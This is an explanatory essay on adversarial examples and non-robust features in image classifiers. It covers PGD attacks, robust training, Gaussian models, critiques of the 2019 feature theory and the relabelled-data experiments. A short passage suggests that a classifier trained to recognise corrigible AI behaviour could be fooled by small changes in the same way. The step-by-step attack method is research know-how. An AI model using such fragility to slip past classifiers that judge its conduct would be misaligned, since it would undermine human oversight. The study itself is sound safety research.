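# Non-robust predictive features: why classifiers of clear human categories are fragile, and whether a classifier of corrigible behaviour would be too

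## Clear categories and classifiers that small changes can fool

Non-robust features are patterns in data that help a machine-learning model predict the right label, but that a tiny, deliberate change to the input can reverse. The idea comes from research on image recognition. Image classifiers sort ordinary photographs into categories such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes almost perfectly. Yet anyone with access to such a classifier can usually compute a change to a picture that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the classifier return the wrong category. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced much of this weakness to non-robust features, a claim that other researchers then tested and disputed. Models that learn from human judgements of an AI system's behaviour,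 such as whether it is willing to accept correction, may have the same weakness.

### What a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For images, the input is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a small data set used in much of this research, is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The ten labels are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

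Most current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights (θ). The network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. To train it, a developer collects images x with their correct labels y and chooses a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is lower when the network gives the correct label a higher probability. An algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over many batches of images until the average loss is low.

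Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The trained network divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. Training constrains these boundaries only through the training images, which cover almost none of the space. Elsewhere, the position of a boundary is an incidental result of the training process.

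Developers then test the network on images that they kept out of training and measure the share it labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary model scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10. This score is an average over inputs similar to the training data. It could stay at 99.5% even if every test image were very close to inputs that the model mislabels, as long as hardly any test images were among those inputs. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, lists as a related limitation that the inputs a model receives in use do not come from the training distribution. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares high-scoring classifiers to a Potemkin village, which is convincing only from the usual viewpoints.

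### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that small changes to a picture can fool deep networks. A small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so it should not alter the label either. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. For every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found one that was hard to see. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled one whole column of their altered pictures "ostrich", although the typical pixel value had moved by less than one per cent of its range.

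Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. It got none right after adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

An adversarial example, then, is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier errs although a person's judgement of the input stays the same. The stated limit is the perturbation set: all the changes δ that the attacker may add to an image x. Usually it contains every δ whose size is at most some number ε, and researchers measure size in two main ways:

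‖δ‖∞ = the largest change to any single number in the image

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance

The most common limit for CIFAR-10 in the first measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is ε = 8/255. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under this limit, each of the image's 3,072 values can rise or fall by at most eight of the original steps, about 3% of the range, and all of them can change at once. In the second measure, the ℓ2 norm, Ilyas and colleagues used a limit of 0.5. An attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it evenly over the whole image, which moves each value by a little over two steps. This limit is much tighter than the first, because a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

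Both numbers only approximate "a person would not notice". *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection programs pick out nearly all the altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small human study that about one in ten images altered under this limit no longer fits its original label. Those images stay within ε but don't meet the definition, because people's judgement of them has changed too.

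A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the products, and picks a label by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Adding δ shifts the total by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. The most damaging change under an ℓ∞ limit moves every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative (or the exact reverse). As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the total then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the size of an average weight. If all the weights are of equal size and each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by less than twice the size of one weight.

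Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed larger changes (ε = 0.25), but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

### Computing the change

No such formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so attackers search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the attacker has a photograph that the network correctly labels "dog" and wants the label "airplane". This is a targeted attack because it aims at one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In the notation of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker wants the image x′ that minimises L(x′, airplane) while keeping ‖x′ − x‖ at most ε. PGD searches for this image as follows.

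1. Start from the photograph itself. (Some versions start from a random point within the limit.)
2. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss as if "airplane" were the correct label. At first this loss is large.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The weights stay fixed. Training uses the same calculus with the roles swapped, holding the images fixed and moving the weights.
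4. Move the image a short step in the direction opposite to the gradient, so that the loss for "airplane" falls.
5. If the image has now strayed outside the limit, replace it with the nearest image inside. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
6. Go back to step 2.

Written out for an ℓ2 limit, with g for the gradient, α for the step length and Π for the projection, each round is

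x′ ← Π( x′ − α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker keeps only the sign of each component of g, so every pixel value moves by the same amount at each step, and the projection caps each value's total change at ε. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues took 100 steps of length 0.1 within a limit of 0.5. Five steps in the same direction would reach the edge of the allowed region, so most of the steps can move along that edge to reduce the loss for "airplane" further. The network labels the resulting picture an airplane, though any viewer would call it a dog.

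The untargeted version increases the loss for "dog" without aiming for any particular wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single large step of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, which takes less computation but is a weaker attack.

PGD searches for the most damaging small change to an image, but it could miss it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were all similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also granted that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD could not find, so the damage PGD does is a lower bound on the damage possible.

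### Robust accuracy and transfer

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each input. The two can differ greatly. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 that had a standard accuracy of 95.25%. When an attacker could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.25, its accuracy fell to 4.49%, and with a limit of 0.5 it fell to zero.

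Nobody can compute the worst change exactly, so published figures depend on the strength of the attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore created *RobustBench*, a benchmark that runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, against every model. In Bunzel's survey of its entries in July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its developers used adversarial training, which means training on images altered to make the current model err. Its standard accuracy is 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score only about 90% on images attacked in this way, because some no longer look like the object they are labelled as, so the model's shortfall is a little smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

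An image altered to mislead one network often misleads another trained separately, which surprised the first researchers to work on adversarial examples. They call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each half. They then altered test images to mislead a network trained on the first half and gave them to a network trained on the second. The second network got 5.9% of the altered images wrong, against 2.1% of the unaltered ones. When they made the alterations somewhat stronger, its error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of equal strength produced an error rate of 2.7%.

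Different models tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on attacked digits, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Because attacks transfer between models, an attacker can develop one on a similar model without access to the target. Transfer also suggests that these models share whatever makes them vulnerable.

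### Why vagueness is not the explanation

Some categories, such as hill and mountain, have no sharp boundary, and a classifier of them can rightly change its answer after a small change to a borderline case. The dog in the example above is not a borderline case, since people agree that it is a dog both before and after the attack. By human judgement, few photographs are near the line between dog and airplane, yet nearly every photograph lies close to some boundary of an ordinary network. The fragility therefore comes from the boundaries the network learned, not from any vagueness in the concept. The ambiguous images that Bartoldson and colleagues found do little to change this conclusion. They make up about a tenth of the images attacked under the looser limit, while the ordinary network of Ilyas and colleagues lost all of its accuracy even under the tighter one.

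Before 2019, researchers mostly attributed adversarial examples to defects in the models. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples occupy pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Others blamed overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its particular training set. If they were right, more data, stronger penalties on complexity or averaging over several models should have helped. But adversarial examples transfer between networks with different training sets, which should not share accidental patterns, and when Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits. They proposed instead that networks are locally linear, meaning that they respond to small changes much as a linear classifier does, so the changes add up. The remedy would then be training methods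 that can fit more nonlinear models. This explanation assumed that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region of a network, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they do not. A third family of explanations appealed to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where any boundary may pass close to most points. Taken strictly, this would make a cure impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the partly robust networks that now exist. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) adds that it does not explain why such simple methods find adversarial examples. Taken loosely, it made adversarial examples look like oddities that better regularisation or some cleaning of the inputs might remove without reducing accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner judged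 that nearly every early intuition about adversarial examples had been wrong.

The puzzle matters beyond image recognition because some people hope to train AI systems to be corrigible. An AI system is corrigible if it is disposed to let its overseers correct it, redirect it or shut it down, without deceiving or obstructing them. An overseer is the person or system whose judgements supply the training labels for the AI system's behaviour. Agreement among overseers about which behaviour is corrigible would support that hope, but it may not be enough. People agree about dogs and airplanes at least as well, and the networks still did not learn a reliable boundary between them.

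## What makes a feature predictive but not robust

To test whether non-robust features explain these unreliable boundaries, Ilyas and colleagues first had to define what a feature is, when it predicts the label and when it is fragile. People judge a photograph by patterns such as ears and tails and overlook others, but training makes a network use any pattern that helps predict the label.

### Useful features and robust features

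The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, though they extend easily to more. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a single number. That number might be a measure of how furry the animal in a picture looks, or a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could describe in words. To put all features on one scale, Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

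A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data distribution. For a single input, y · f(x) is positive if the feature has the same sign as the label and negative if it has the opposite sign. When the two classes are equally common, the average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label, which would be 1 for a feature that always equals the label. A feature with a negative correlation is no less informative, since −f is then useful.

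A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the infimum over all δ in Δ(x)

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed for x, and the infimum is the lowest value of y · f that an attacker can reach within that set. The feature is robust if the average of these lowest values across inputs is still above zero.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Read strictly, this means the attacker has to make the feature's average correlation with the label negative, not just weaken it. Robustness also depends on the perturbation set, so the same feature can be robust at one ε and non-robust at a larger one.

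*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a version of these definitions for several classes, in which a feature for one class is non-robust if the attack makes it correlate with a different class.

### Why ordinary training ignores the difference

In this framework a classifier is linear, but it weights features instead of pixel values. With a weight w_f for each feature and a constant b, it returns

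C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for equally common classes this loss equals

− Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

Each feature enters the loss only through its usefulness. The loss contains no δ, so raising the weight of a feature with usefulness 0.5 lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5, whether an attacker could reverse that feature easily or not at all. The losses developers use in practice are more complicated and also account for how much one feature duplicates another, but they too depend only on unmodified inputs.

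A developer has to change the loss for this difference to affect training. Adversarial training minimises E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], the average loss after the worst permitted change δ to each input. Relying on a fragile feature can increase this loss overall.

### A model with two coordinates

Ilyas and colleagues then worked through a case simple enough for exact mathematics. A fair coin decides the label y, and the input comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean y · μ. The two classes therefore lie opposite each other around the origin. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the values under which the observed inputs are most probable. It then classifies a new input by

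sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

This is a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, each weight is the coordinate's mean divided by its variance, so a coordinate with low variance can get a large weight even if its mean is small.

Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with μ = (1, 0.2) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01). In the positive class x₁ averages 1 and x₂ averages 0.2, and in the negative class the averages are −1 and −0.2. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The gap between the classes is five times as wide in x₁ as in x₂, but the spread within each class is ten times as wide, so x₂ separates the classes better. The weights are 1/1 = 1 for x₁ and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for x₂.

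The accuracy of this rule is Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. With both coordinates, it is Φ(√5), or about 98.7%. With x₁ alone it would be 84.1%, and with x₂ alone 97.7%. A learner optimized only for accuracy should therefore rely on x₂.

The mean of the positive class lies 1.02 from the midpoint between the classes, but only 5/√401 ≈ 0.25 from the classifier's boundary, the line x₁ + 20x₂ = 0. The shortest path from the mean to the boundary lowers x₂ by 0.25 and x₁ by about 0.01. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.25 in ℓ2 distance can therefore make the classifier misclassify about half of all inputs, including those it already gets wrong, so its robust accuracy is about 50%.

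After rescaling to unit variance over both classes together, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.71 and x₂ of 0.89. Under attack with a limit of 0.25, these fall to 0.53 and −0.22. The definitions therefore classify x₁ as a robust feature and x₂ as a useful non-robust one at this limit. The feature x₂ is fragile because its entire signal is small compared with the attacker's limit, whether or not people find it obscure.

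### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two ways of measuring a change. The attacker's limit is set in ordinary distance, but the classifier responds to the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures a change relative to the natural spread of the data. In the example, this is √(δ₁² + 100δ₂²). A step of 0.25 along x₁ is a quarter of a standard deviation. The same step along x₂ is two and a half standard deviations and takes an average member of one class past the midpoint, though both steps use the same amount of the attacker's limit.

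Their Theorem 1 puts a number on the disagreement. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker pays a price for larger changes, at a rate C. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher the less probable an input is under the Gaussian fitted to its own class. For a classifier that learned without any attacker in mind, the attack raises the average loss by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, this is smallest when every coordinate has the same variance, which is exactly when the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance up to a constant factor. With C = 200, x₁ contributes about 0.01 to the total in the example and x₂ contributes 3. If the two coordinates split the same total variance equally, they would contribute about 0.04 between them.

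However, Theorem 1 proves less than "vulnerability" suggests, because it measures how badly an attack worsens the model's fit, not how many inputs end up with the wrong label. The mean μ does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether the two classes almost overlap or are far apart. This is because the attacker in the proof pushes each input further from the mean of its own class, and half the time that is away from the other class. The comparison of 1.02 with 0.25 is better evidence about wrong labels.

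### What robust training does to the weights

Theorem 2 concerns a learner that chooses μ and Σ to minimise the loss on attacked inputs. It learns the true mean, as before, but its covariance matrix becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where λ falls as the attacker's limit ε rises. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ. As the limit grows, the identity matrix makes up more of the blend, and the learner treats every direction as somewhat noisier than it is. This hardly affects a coordinate that was noisy already, but it matters a great deal for one with a small variance.

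When λ = 100, which corresponds to a limit of about 0.06 in the example, the learned variance of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.02 and that of x₂ from 0.01 to 0.026. The weight on x₂ drops from 20 to 7.6, while the weight on x₁ stays close to 1. The distance from the class mean to the boundary grows from 0.25 to 0.33, and standard accuracy falls from 98.7% to 97.8%.

The proof holds only for small ε. It also replaces the real attacker with one who applies a single linear rule to all inputs and stays within the limit only on average. This substitute becomes equivalent to the real attacker as the number of coordinates grows, but it is not equivalent when there are only two coordinates. Like Theorem 1, the result concerns likelihood rather than errors.

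A separate result removes these doubts, at least for Gaussian data. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues that gives the classifier with the fewest possible errors under attack. The attacker shifts each class towards the other by a vector z, chosen within the limit to bring the two means as close as possible in Mahalanobis distance. The best robust classifier is the ordinary classifier for the shifted classes, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z). For an ℓ2 limit, these weights can be rewritten as (Σ + tI)⁻¹μ, where t grows with ε. This is again the covariance blended with the identity, though the exact mixture differs from the one in Theorem 2.

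For the two-coordinate example and a limit of 0.25, t is about 0.19. The four possible classifiers then compare as follows.

| Classifier | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on unmodified inputs | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 50% |
| x₁ alone | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 77% |
| x₂ alone | 0 and 1 | 97.7% | 31% |
| Best under attack | 0.84 and 0.98 | 89.0% | 80% |

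The best robust classifier still uses x₂, although x₂ is non-robust by definition at this limit. The attacker has to split a single budget between the two coordinates, so a classifier that gives moderate weight to each is harder to defeat than one that uses x₁ alone. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as keeping a classifier from learning a useful but non-robust *combination* of features, which means a feature that is fragile by itself can still deserve a modest weight.

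The gradient of a classifier is the direction in which its score rises fastest. Ilyas and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that, in the worst case over possible means, robust training brings this direction closer to the line that joins the two classes. In the example, the angle between them is 76 degrees for the ordinary classifier and 38 degrees for the best robust one. They offer this as a reason why the gradients of robust image networks tend to look more meaningful to people.

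### Fragile features that borrow their usefulness

The definitions work well for x₁ and x₂. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, tried them on real images and found a case where they go wrong. He considered only linear features, f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_S, where a is a list of pixel weights and dividing by ‖a‖_S gives the feature unit variance. Because f is linear, f(x + δ) is just f(x) + f(δ), and the attacker can do the same damage to every input. The usefulness under attack is therefore

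E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_S

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. The second is the damage from the attack, where ‖a‖* is the length of a for an ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an ℓ∞ attacker. Researchers can use the formula to plot any set of linear features by how useful and how robust they are.

Goh did this for the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images each one accounts for. The fine-detail patterns were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones. None of the patterns seemed to be useful but not robust, so he built some features of that kind from them.

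One method was to discard every pattern above a certain level of robustness and add up the rest, each with the sign that matches the label. Each of these patterns is fragile and nearly useless alone, but their sum is a useful fragile feature. Dan and colleagues show how strong this effect can be by comparing two tasks with d coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the first task, one coordinate has a mean of 6 and the others carry no signal. In the second, every coordinate has a mean of 6/√d. Both tasks are equally easy on unmodified inputs, with an error rate very close to zero. If an attacker can move every coordinate by 6/√d, which is about 0.11 when d is the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the classifier for the first task loses almost no accuracy. In the second task, the attacker can cancel the whole signal, and no classifier can beat guessing. Each coordinate in the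 second task would alone be right only about 54% of the time, so inspecting them one by one would not reveal how much they predict together.

Goh's other method was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The result also meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Suppose we add to the two-coordinate example a third number z, which is unrelated to the label and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes. The mixed feature is x₁ + 10z. On real data 10z hardly varies, so the usefulness of the mixture is 0.705, against 0.707 for x₁ alone. But an attacker who can move z by up to 0.25 can move the mixture by 2.5, and its usefulness under attack falls from 0.53 to −1.07. The mixture gets all of its predictive power from x₁ and nearly all of its fragility from z. Goh calls such features contaminated.

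Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because they rely on fragile patterns that really do predict the label. This explanation is right if the patterns are like x₂, because a classifier that stops using them loses accuracy. If they are like x₁ + 10z, a better-designed network could drop z without losing accuracy, and the fragility would be a flaw in the network. The definition of a non-robust feature does not distinguish between these cases, and Goh considered it an open problem to find one that does.

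### The objection that the definition is vacuous

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and refused to use the definition, which he considered vacuous. He objected that every distribution has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a data set by finding some in it. Every robust feature also has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

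He states this in a footnote without proof. It holds because a feature may be any function, including one that nobody could learn or compute. Start with a robust feature f, and let f′ equal f on every image that can occur in the data. On all other images, let f′ be large and of the wrong sign. Both features have the same averages over the data, so f′ is just as useful as f. But robustness depends on the infimum over every permitted change, so f′ is not robust if each real image has an impossible image within ε that an attacker can reach. (If the data cover the whole space, as Gaussian data do, it is enough to alter f on the points whose coordinates are all rational. These have probability zero, and there is one within any distance of every input.) The contaminated feature x₁ + 10z is a milder version of this construction, since it would match x₁ exactly on the data if z never varied.

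The objection seems mathematically correct, but it applies to the set of features that the definition allows, and one can shrink that set, as several later papers do. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts as features only the outputs of a network's penultimate layer, which feed the final linear classifier. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) does the same, and as its title indicates, whether the fragile features are useful then has to be determined by experiment. Ilyas and colleagues also made this choice when they moved from the definition to their experiments.

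Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, restricted the set in another way. Extremely wide networks, trained in small steps, behave like kernel machines, which label a new input by its similarity to each training input under a fixed measure. Such a machine's prediction can be written as a sum of separate functions, and Tsilivis and Kempe treated each function as a feature. They measured the first 100 features for the task of telling cars from planes, and many were useful but not robust. They say that earlier work, apart from Goh's linear models, had either assumed that networks depend on such features or shown it only indirectly. The leading features also looked much alike across seven network designs, which is some evidence that they reflect the data rather than any one design.

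In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) keep the 2019 formulas but limit the relevant features to "data features", which correlate with the data distribution. That alone would not answer Nakkiran's objection, because f′ also correlates with the data. In practice, they test for these features by training several copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether an altered image changes the copies' average prediction as well as the attacked network's prediction. An arbitrary function like f′ would not pass, since there is no reason for separately trained networks to share it.

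None of these repairs gives the intrinsic definition Nakkiran wanted, meaning one that depends only on the data and not on the family of classifiers or the particular training sample. Definitions in terms of penultimate layers, kernels or retrained copies describe what certain networks extract from certain data. That is probably good enough to explain why existing networks are fragile, but it weakens the claim that the fragility lies in the data themselves.

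Because the definition uses an average correlation, it can also count a feature as robust when its accuracy under attack is low. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ still has a slightly positive correlation under attack at a limit of 0.19, so it counts as robust, but its accuracy is down to 54%. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) describes the same problem for a definition based on class means. If the means are 2.1ε apart, an attacker cannot quite bring them together but can make the two distributions almost coincide. The paper mentions an alternative definition, which calls a feature non-robust if the attacker can make one class look nearly like the other. Tsilivis and Kempe use accuracy instead of correlation, and call a useful feature non-robust only if the attacker can reduce its accuracy to zero or nearly zero. By that standard,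 x₂ would not count as non-robust even at a limit of 0.25, where it still gets 31% right. Two papers that report "non-robust features" may therefore be using different definitions.

### What the reply settles

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted Goh's point about the definition but replied that their experiments establish more than the definition can express. In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a network would classify it as the next class in the list, gave it that class as its new label, and trained a fresh network on the results. The fresh network did not fail on ordinary images, as it should have if the fragile features were all contaminated, like x₁ + 10z. In that case, the alteration would have changed z and left x₁ pointing to the original class. The fresh network would have learned to connect x₁ with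 the wrong label, and z would have been no help on ordinary images.

This is a good argument, and it rules out contamination as the whole explanation: at least some of the fragile features in these data sets carry a signal of their own. But it does not show that contaminated features are rare, or how much of an ordinary network's fragility they account for. A network could have both kinds, and the experiment would still succeed because of the genuine ones. The argument also does not provide a way to tell which kind a given feature is, and someone would have to run the experiment again for a new kind of data.

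The reply to Nakkiran addresses his experiments but not the charge that the theory is vacuous. The best available answer is probably Engstrom and colleagues' passing concession that data may contain useful non-robust features that not every model learns. In that case, the mere existence of such features explains little, as Nakkiran said, and the theory depends on showing that real networks learn them.

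## How training on images that look mislabelled isolated the features

Ilyas and colleagues tried to show this by editing the training data. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so they could not remove the fragile ones directly. They used trained networks to build four new versions of a training set, each designed so that only certain kinds of feature would predict the label correctly. They then trained new networks on each version in the ordinary way, with no attacker, and tested them on unedited photographs with correct labels.

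### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

The first version, the robust data set, keeps the features that a robust network uses and scrambles the rest. Building it starts with a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Let g(x) be the list of values that an image x produces in this network's penultimate layer, which here count as its features. For each training image x with label y, the procedure is as follows.

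1. Pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its label.
2. Adjust the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent to minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂, so that the adjusted image xᵣ produces nearly the same penultimate-layer values as x. For CIFAR-10 this takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1.
3. Store xᵣ with the label y of the first image.

Suppose x shows a dog and x₀ a ship. The robust network responds to xᵣ much as it does to the dog. The fragile patterns in xᵣ come mostly from the ship, and since x₀ was chosen at random, they carry no information about y. This assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues state, that the pixel changes in step 2 do not affect the features that the robust network ignores. To a person, the finished images look similar to the originals, so the labels seem right.

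As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. A person looking at this non-robust data set would mostly see x₀, for example a ship labelled "dog". The CIFAR-10 results were as follows, with ε measured in ℓ2 distance.

| Training data and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
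| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust data set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust data set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The third network withstands about half of the attacks at the smaller limit, even though it never encountered an attack during training. To check that their attack was not just too weak, Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps of PGD and tried a second attack loss, and the accuracy levelled off at about 48%. Their results held when the fresh network had a different architecture from the one used to build the data, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard ingredient of training, such as a particular architecture or optimisation algorithm, can be enough to make a network fragile whatever the data.

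The result is well below the 82.5% from adversarial training. Part of the gap is ordinary overfitting, since robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is 77.3% on the rebuilt training images but 62.5% on test images rebuilt in the same way. Robust accuracy falls further, to 48.3%, on normal test photographs because they differ from the rebuilt ones. Some fragile patterns may also have survived the rebuilding if the assumption behind step 2 is only roughly true.

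The control shows that the rebuilding procedure does not produce robustness by itself. Surprisingly, a network trained on pictures that mostly seem unrelated to their labels still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. This accuracy might not come from changes too small to notice, because the procedure does not limit how far the pixels can move from x₀. The other two data sets have such a limit.

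### Attacked images with new labels

To build the two training sets, Ilyas and colleagues used targeted PGD against an ordinary network to push every image in the original training set towards a class t, keeping each change within the usual limit (0.5 for CIFAR-10). They then labelled each altered image t. The two sets differ only in how t was chosen. In the random set, t is equally likely to be any of the ten classes. In the deterministic set, t is always the next class in the list, so dogs are labelled "frog", frogs are labelled "horse", and trucks, which come last, are labelled "airplane".

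Both sets look like ordinary photographs with bad labels. About nine in ten labels are wrong in the random set, and all of them are wrong in the deterministic set. The attack's limit keeps the visible parts of the dog almost unchanged, so its robust features still indicate a dog. In the random set, these features are almost useless for predicting the new label, because t does not depend on what the photograph shows. In the deterministic set, they predict the new label very well, but a classifier that relies on them learns the false rule that things with dog features are frogs. In both sets, the attack changes the non-robust features so that they indicate the new label. Any of these that are useful features also indicate that label in ordinary photographs.

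A network that learned only robust features should score about 10% on correctly labelled photographs after training on the random set, the same as guessing. After training on the deterministic set, it should score close to zero, because it would label nearly every dog a frog.

Ilyas and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds, fish and insects. The limit for restricted ImageNet was 3. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

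| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All four results on the relabelled sets are far above chance. The fresh network must have learned patterns that the attack put into the training images, and these patterns also helped it classify test photographs that nobody had attacked. The same patterns must therefore occur naturally in photographs and go with the correct label there. If the attack had exploited only accidents of the first network's training sample, the patterns would have been useless on new photographs. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected, where accuracy was 55% after training on the random set and 44% after training on the deterministic one. *Useful nonrobust features are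 ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports similar findings for medical images.

Both kinds of feature predict the labels in the deterministic set, so it also allows a direct comparison between them. The network scored 43.7% on test photographs with their true labels. Ilyas and colleagues then shifted the test labels by one class, as they had in the training set, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog. The network scored 16.2% on these labels, which shows that it followed the invisible patterns more often than the visible ones. About 40% of its answers matched neither set of labels.

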